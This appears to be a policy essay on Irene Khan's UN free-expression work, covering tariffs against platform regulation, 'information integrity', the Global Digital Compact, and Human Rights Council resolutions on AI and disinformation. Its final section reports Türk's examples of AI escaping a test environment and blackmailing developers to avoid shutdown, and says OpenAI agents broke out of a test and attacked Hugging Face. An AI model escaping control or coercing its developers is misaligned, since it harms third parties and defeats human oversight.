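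Khan criticised this policy at the Council in June 2026. She said that when the most powerful government uses tariffs and sanctions to stop others from regulating its companies, free expression becomes "fodder for geopolitics, a commodity for trade" (AFP, 2026).

The American argument has more merit than its use in tariff disputes suggests. Platforms often find it cheapest to apply one set of rules everywhere, so a European law can affect what Americans read. Khan's own recommendation that platforms adopt globally consistent policies would strengthen that effect, although she wants those policies to follow international law, not European law. Khan also told the General Assembly that governments undermine international norms when they dismiss limits on hate speech as censorship. But the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 with a reservation to the article that requires bans on incitement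 to hatred, so it is entitled to reject such bans at home. The reservation gives it no authority over other countries' laws.

The evidence on whether foreign rules amount to censorship is mixed. The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. None of these findings required X to remove a post. Brazil is a harder case for Khan, because her elections report repeats civil society's concern that the country's electoral court had gone too far by removing posts and blocking profiles on its own initiative and in secret. She and Washington object to some of the same conduct. Her remedy would be public orders and independent review, whereas a tariff punishes Brazilian exporters who had no part in the court's decisions.

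### Governments that regulate in order to censor

Khan told journalists in June 2026 that states, including liberal democracies, often regulate to censor speech rather than to protect rights. Her elections report gives many examples, including Tunisia's use of a cybercrime law to imprison candidates and journalists, and India's reported orders that platforms block hundreds of activists' accounts before its 2024 election. Platforms often comply with such orders because refusal can bring severe legal consequences. Khan regards them as complicit when their compliance breaches international standards, and wants them to contest the orders, apply them as narrowly as possible and publish them.

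Khan's main safeguard is a regulator that is independent of politicians and supervises companies' procedures rather than individual posts. The Digital Services Act, which she calls promising "despite some limitations", falls short on both counts. The European Commission, a political executive, enforces it against the largest platforms. The Act also requires those platforms to reduce risks to elections and public debate, and deleting lawful posts is often the easiest way to appear diligent. Free expression is among the interests the Act protects, so the Commission could also penalise excessive removal if it chose to.

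South Africa has tried an arrangement with less government involvement. Its electoral commission and Media Monitoring Africa run a portal where the public can report online harms. Independent experts assess each complaint and recommend what to do, and anyone can appeal or read the archive of cases. This design makes secret censorship difficult, but it also gives the commission little power over technology companies. When the commission asked Google, Meta and X for records about how they handled elections, all three reportedly resisted.

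## Khan and the UN's rules for AI and information

A common standard might help an electoral commission that cannot get records from Google. The UN produced two while Khan was Special Rapporteur: the Global Principles for Information Integrity, published in June 2024, and the Global Digital Compact, adopted that September. Neither is legally binding. Both cover much of what Khan worked on, which raises the question of how much of either came from her.

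### From a Code of Conduct to Global Principles

In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed a Code of Conduct for information integrity on digital platforms. The UN's call for comments, in eTrade for all's *Code of Conduct*, described it as voluntary guidance for governments, platforms and others, "firmly rooted in human rights". Guterres wanted platforms to move away from business models that put engagement ahead of human rights, and he warned governments against blanket internet shutdowns. Khan had made both points in 2021. A year after Guterres's proposal, the Code had become the Global Principles, a set of recommendations that no one is required to sign.

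Khan's visible role in this is very small. The policy brief containing the proposal cites a 2021 publication on women journalists from her mandate, in a footnote that also lists statements by other UN experts. She does not appear to have published a submission, letter or speech on the Code. Guterres may have taken the point about business models from her, but many campaigners were also making it.

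### Why "information integrity" worries free-speech lawyers

In the 2023 brief, Guterres defined information integrity as the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information. The Global Principles instead describe it as a pluralistic information space that serves human rights, peaceful societies and a sustainable future. The two ideas are quite different, and neither has a settled legal meaning. The Covenant does not include integrity or truth among the aims for which a state may restrict expression.

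Suppose a government bans content that damages information integrity, and a newspaper then reports more flood deaths than the ministry has admitted. A defamation case would require someone to point to a damaged reputation. Under the new law, an official might only have to show that the report was inconsistent with reliable sources, and might also get to decide that the ministry is the reliable source. Consistency is an especially bad test for journalism because a good investigation often contradicts what everyone had been told.

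ARTICLE 19 (2024) shared Guterres's concern about disinformation and state propaganda but found the proposed Code unclear in its scope, purpose and wording. According to a summary by the Global Democracy Coalition, it wanted human rights to be the reason for having a Code, not just one of its principles. In *UN: Global Digital Compact must prioritise human rights*, ARTICLE 19 also called the Compact's framing of disinformation and hate speech "too vague" and warned that governments could use it to crack down on dissent.

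The term "information integrity" is useful because it covers problems that no law about individual false posts deals with. Newspaper closures, hidden bot networks and secret ranking systems all make it harder to find out what is true. A government can fund local reporting in the name of information integrity without threatening anyone's speech, but the term becomes dangerous when it is used as a ground for removing posts.

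When Khan presented her reports in June 2025 and June 2026, she spoke of the "information environment". In 2025 she said that digital technology and social media had degraded the electoral information environment as never before, according to ReliefWeb's *Reverse the decline of freedom of expression*. An environment "polluted" by lies is hardly a more exact concept than information that lacks integrity, and a censor could use either phrase. Khan relies on the three-part test to protect against that. She told journalists in 2026 that states must neither legitimise prohibited speech nor prohibit legitimate expression, according to the UN transcript.

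### The Global Digital Compact

Governments pledged in 2020 to improve digital cooperation, and in 2021 Guterres proposed a compact on shared principles, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. The second revision, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), recognised a need for human oversight of technology that would "enable the full enjoyment of human rights". The third revision was due to pass in July 2024 unless a state objected by a deadline, and states did object. Negotiators had published the earlier drafts but not this one, as campaigners complained in Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024). It is therefore hard to trace late changes to whoever proposed them.

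Khan does not seem to have published a submission here either. Her earlier reports show what she wanted, so her positions can still be compared with the text that governments adopted.

| What Khan had asked for | What governments agreed in the Compact |
|---|---|
| Human rights due diligence by companies, including a review of their business models | A call for due diligence throughout a technology's life cycle, without the review of business models |
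| No internet shutdowns | A commitment to refrain from them |
| Restrictions on false speech only if they pass the three-part test | A commitment to avoid restrictions that breach international law, without spelling out the test |
| Openness about how platforms rank and moderate posts, and appeals for users | A call for openness about both, and for access to an effective remedy |
| Support for independent media and media literacy | Commitments on both |
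| Regulators independent of government | No equivalent commitment |

The overlap is large, but it is weak evidence of influence because most of these demands were already common in UN human rights documents and campaigners' submissions. The missing item matters more than the overlap, because a government can keep every promise in the table while one of its own ministries supervises the platforms.

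### The Council debate of June 2026

Khan presented her final report to the Human Rights Council on 17 June 2026. Most speakers were friendly. In its *HRC62* statement (2026), the European Union endorsed her account of a growing imbalance of power between states and technology companies and asked which measures would work best. Britain's human rights ambassador, Eleanor Sanders, praised Khan's independence in *UN Human Rights Council 62* (2026) and asked how states could make companies respect free expression while "avoiding over-regulation". Speaking for the Nordic and Baltic states, Pundurs (2026), in *UN Human Rights Council 62nd Session*, took up her most distinctive argument, sharing her concern that AI and algorithm-driven platforms increasingly affect how people form their opinions.

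A government has to do very little to offer this kind of support. After visiting Germany in January, Khan reported to the same session that the country was using criminal law excessively, including against Palestinian and climate activists. The day after the debate, she criticised Britain for arresting people who held up signs supporting Palestine Action, a protest group it had banned under terrorism law. She told journalists that such countries cannot expect their foreign policy on free expression to work if they do not follow it at home.

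India and China objected, according to a paraphrase of their statements by GICJ (2026), a Geneva human rights organisation. India said Khan's findings showed persistent biases and inconsistencies, and that states need regulatory tools to deal with real online harms such as cybercrime, child exploitation and disinformation. China said she had relied on misinformation and unsubstantiated allegations about its domestic policies, including Hong Kong's National Security Law. It accused her of politicising human rights and called for objectivity, impartiality and non-interference. It also said free expression should not be a pretext for undermining national security, social stability or public order.

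Khan can accept much of India's case. The Covenant, which India ratified in 1979, lets states restrict expression to protect the rights of others, plainly including children. The disagreement is about particular measures, such as the reported orders to block hundreds of activists' accounts before the 2024 election. India would have to show why each measure was necessary, and a general reference to online harms is not enough.

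The Covenant also lists national security and public order as legitimate aims, but not social stability. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it, so its appeal to non-interference has some merit for the mainland. Hong Kong was a poor example to choose, because the Covenant applied there under British rule and remains in force under the territory's Basic Law.

Russia and Türkiye instead adopted part of Khan's diagnosis. Both complained about states and technology companies joining forces; Russia referred to "certain countries" and Türkiye to dominant states. Both seemed to apply Khan's point about concentrated power to other countries rather than to themselves.

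GICJ's summary of Khan's closing remarks records no direct reply to India or China. Her answer to governments in general is that international law is adequate but political will is missing. She told journalists that governments "were the ones who created these obligations" and that she was only asking them to stay true to them. At the same press conference she called the legal frameworks for AI "extremely weak". That seems to contradict her view of international law, unless she meant national law, which users need because the Covenant alone gives them no claim against a platform. Even a government with the political will to act would still not know how much steering amounts to interference with opinion.

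### What the Council adopted in July 2026

On 6 July 2026, during the same 62nd session, the Council adopted one resolution on disinformation and another on freedom of expression. Both passed without a vote, although India and China were members and either could have asked for one.

Khan's work clearly influenced the disinformation resolution. In the preamble, the UN Human Rights Council (2026) cited by number her 2023 report on gendered disinformation and her 2022 report, *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression during armed conflicts* (Khan, 2022). The Council expressed concern about synthetic media and non-consensual intimate images made to target women journalists and politicians. It also encouraged companies to review their business models, especially the role of algorithms and ranking in amplifying disinformation, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council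 Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression* (2026). Governments had left that request out of the Compact two years earlier.

The Council also urged states to stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law, wording that closely follows a General Assembly resolution on AI that the United States sponsored in March 2024. In the free-expression resolution, the Council went further and said that nobody should develop such applications either, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution* (2026). The Council did not identify any system that meets this description.

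The Council also called on states to develop ways of showing where digital content comes from, "where technically feasible and appropriate". There are several methods:

- A camera or editing program can attach a signed record of who made a picture and how it was altered.
- An AI developer can build a watermark into the output, which people cannot see but software can detect.
- A platform can put a visible label on the post.

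None of these measures requires anyone to remove speech, so they fit Khan's approach better than a ban on deepfakes would, but they are easy to get around. A screenshot usually loses the signed record, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. If people come to expect labels, an unlabelled fake may look more genuine. Labels also show only how a picture was made, not whether the report is true. The Venezuelan journalists who presented the news through AI avatars were reporting real events, and an authentic photograph with a false caption would pass every check. A signed record can also identify the photographer, which is dangerous in a country that jails journalists. States could avoid that by making it optional to include the creator's identity.

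The Council requested two studies from the UN human rights office. One will cover the use of AI to spread disinformation, including synthetic media and coordinated campaigns. The other will cover emerging and transnational threats to free expression, including AI misuse. Both are due at the Council's 67th session, which should fall in early 2028 if the Council keeps to its usual three sessions a year. That is a long wait given how much generative AI changed between Khan's 2021 and 2025 reports.

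The Universal Rights Group, which follows the Council closely, criticizes this way of working in its *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026). It complains that sponsors keep looking for new angles and "strong language" while paying little attention to whether anything changes in the countries concerned. If Khan is right that the law is adequate, her supporters should share this concern.

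### A smaller coalition or a universal forum

Khan herself proposes a coalition of states, civil society, experts and media that would press for human rights to be central to the development of new technology. When a journalist asked what hope there was for this, she acknowledged there were already many such groups. One of them, the Media Freedom Coalition, has 51 member countries, according to its *HRC62 Interactive Dialogue on Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression* (2026). But Khan wanted something "much more focused", with medium-sized powers and smaller countries supporting one another and helping governments that lack the capacity to regulate. Together they would tell the countries where the big companies are based that free expression is not a matter for tariff negotiations.

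She did not say who would convene the coalition or what members would owe one another. Those details matter because a joint statement would not have done much for Brazilian exporters facing a 50 per cent tariff. Members would need to share the cost, perhaps by opening their markets to the targeted country's goods or by enforcing similar platform rules at the same time, so that the United States could not single one out. Khan also looks to liberal democracies to lead, though she told the same journalists that several were suppressing lawful speech.

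In the Compact, governments agreed to create a universal forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and a scientific panel to inform it. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs and nearly 4,000 participants. Estonia's co-chair said the aim was to understand differences better, not to eliminate them (the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*). When states were negotiating the rules for the Dialogue and the panel, campaigners objected that the draft did not mention coordination with UN human rights bodies, including the special rapporteurs (ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025)).

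Guterres opened the meeting by warning about the speed of AI, the concentration of power and the loss of truth (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The last two are close to Khan's concerns. He also called for a child safety pledge under which companies would test any system that children can access, which resembles her preference for safer products over age bans. But he did not mention freedom of expression. He spoke of lies that are as persuasive as the truth, and a listener could have concluded that the answer was to suppress them. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in 2027.

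### Türk's red lines

When Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, opened the Council's 63rd session on 7 September 2026, he shared the fear of some people in the industry that the most advanced AI systems might become "an existential risk to humanity", according to Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). He wanted the countries that host AI companies, and those in their supply chains, to unite around "agreed red lines", as Citizen Digital's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026) reported.

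Türk's examples of AI that is too powerful were a system that escapes its testing environment and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. In July, OpenAI agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) noted that the European Union already bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but that none of these bans limits a system's capabilities. Türk also asked for independent verification, so companies would not be the only ones checking their own models.

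He said that a handful of men had almost unlimited power over AI. Khan had made a similar point in June, when she spoke of a handful of companies and "oligarchs" making decisions for billions of people. She does not appear to have taken a public position on existential risk. She did tell the Council that AI had "run amok", but GICJ understood her to mean that technology was moving faster than the rules for it.

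The two proposals also need different countries to cooperate. Brazil or South Africa can regulate a feed or chatbot used there even if the United States objects, and a coalition would make this easier. But a model that escapes during a test in California may have no users in either country, so Türk's red lines would depend on the governments that host the most advanced developers, above all the United States and China. The United States stopped taking part in the Human Rights Council in 2025, and China had told Khan in June to respect non-interference.
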